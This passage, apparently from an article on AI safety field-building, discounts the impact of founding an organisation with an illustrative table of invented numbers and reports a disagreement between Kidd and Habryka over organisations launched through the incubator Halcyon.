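A researcher who leaves a safety job to start an organisation and hires ten people could be increasing their impact by much less than tenfold.

| Adjustment, with invented numbers | Researchers added |
|---|---|
| The organisation hires ten people | 10 |
| Six would have worked on AI safety anyway | 4 |
| Half of such organisations fail before doing useful work | 2 |
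| In 30 per cent of cases, someone else would have started a similar one | 1.4 |
| A quarter of the extra people work on problems that don't matter | 1.05 |

The founder has also given up their own work as a researcher, so the gain is almost nothing. If all ten people came from outside the field and the other numbers stayed the same, the organisation would add about 2.6 researchers, a much smaller multiplier than ten. By this calculation, founders add the most when they bring in new people and the least when they hire from other safety organisations.

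An average can also obscure a few large successes. Kidd expects most start-ups to fail even in a healthy field, but one organisation that grows to 50 people could make up for many failures. His case would then be strong even if the typical founder achieved less than the typical researcher, as long as the failures did little harm.

Incubators could test this by publishing a record of every organisation they have backed, including those that closed, showing where the staff came from and what they did afterwards, though someone would still have to judge the organisations' work. Kidd said that seven organisations Halcyon had helped to launch were reasons for optimism. Habryka was excited about two of them, quite negative about one and neutral or unsure about the rest. He offered to bet on how they would look in five years, as judged by a panel of trusted outsiders.
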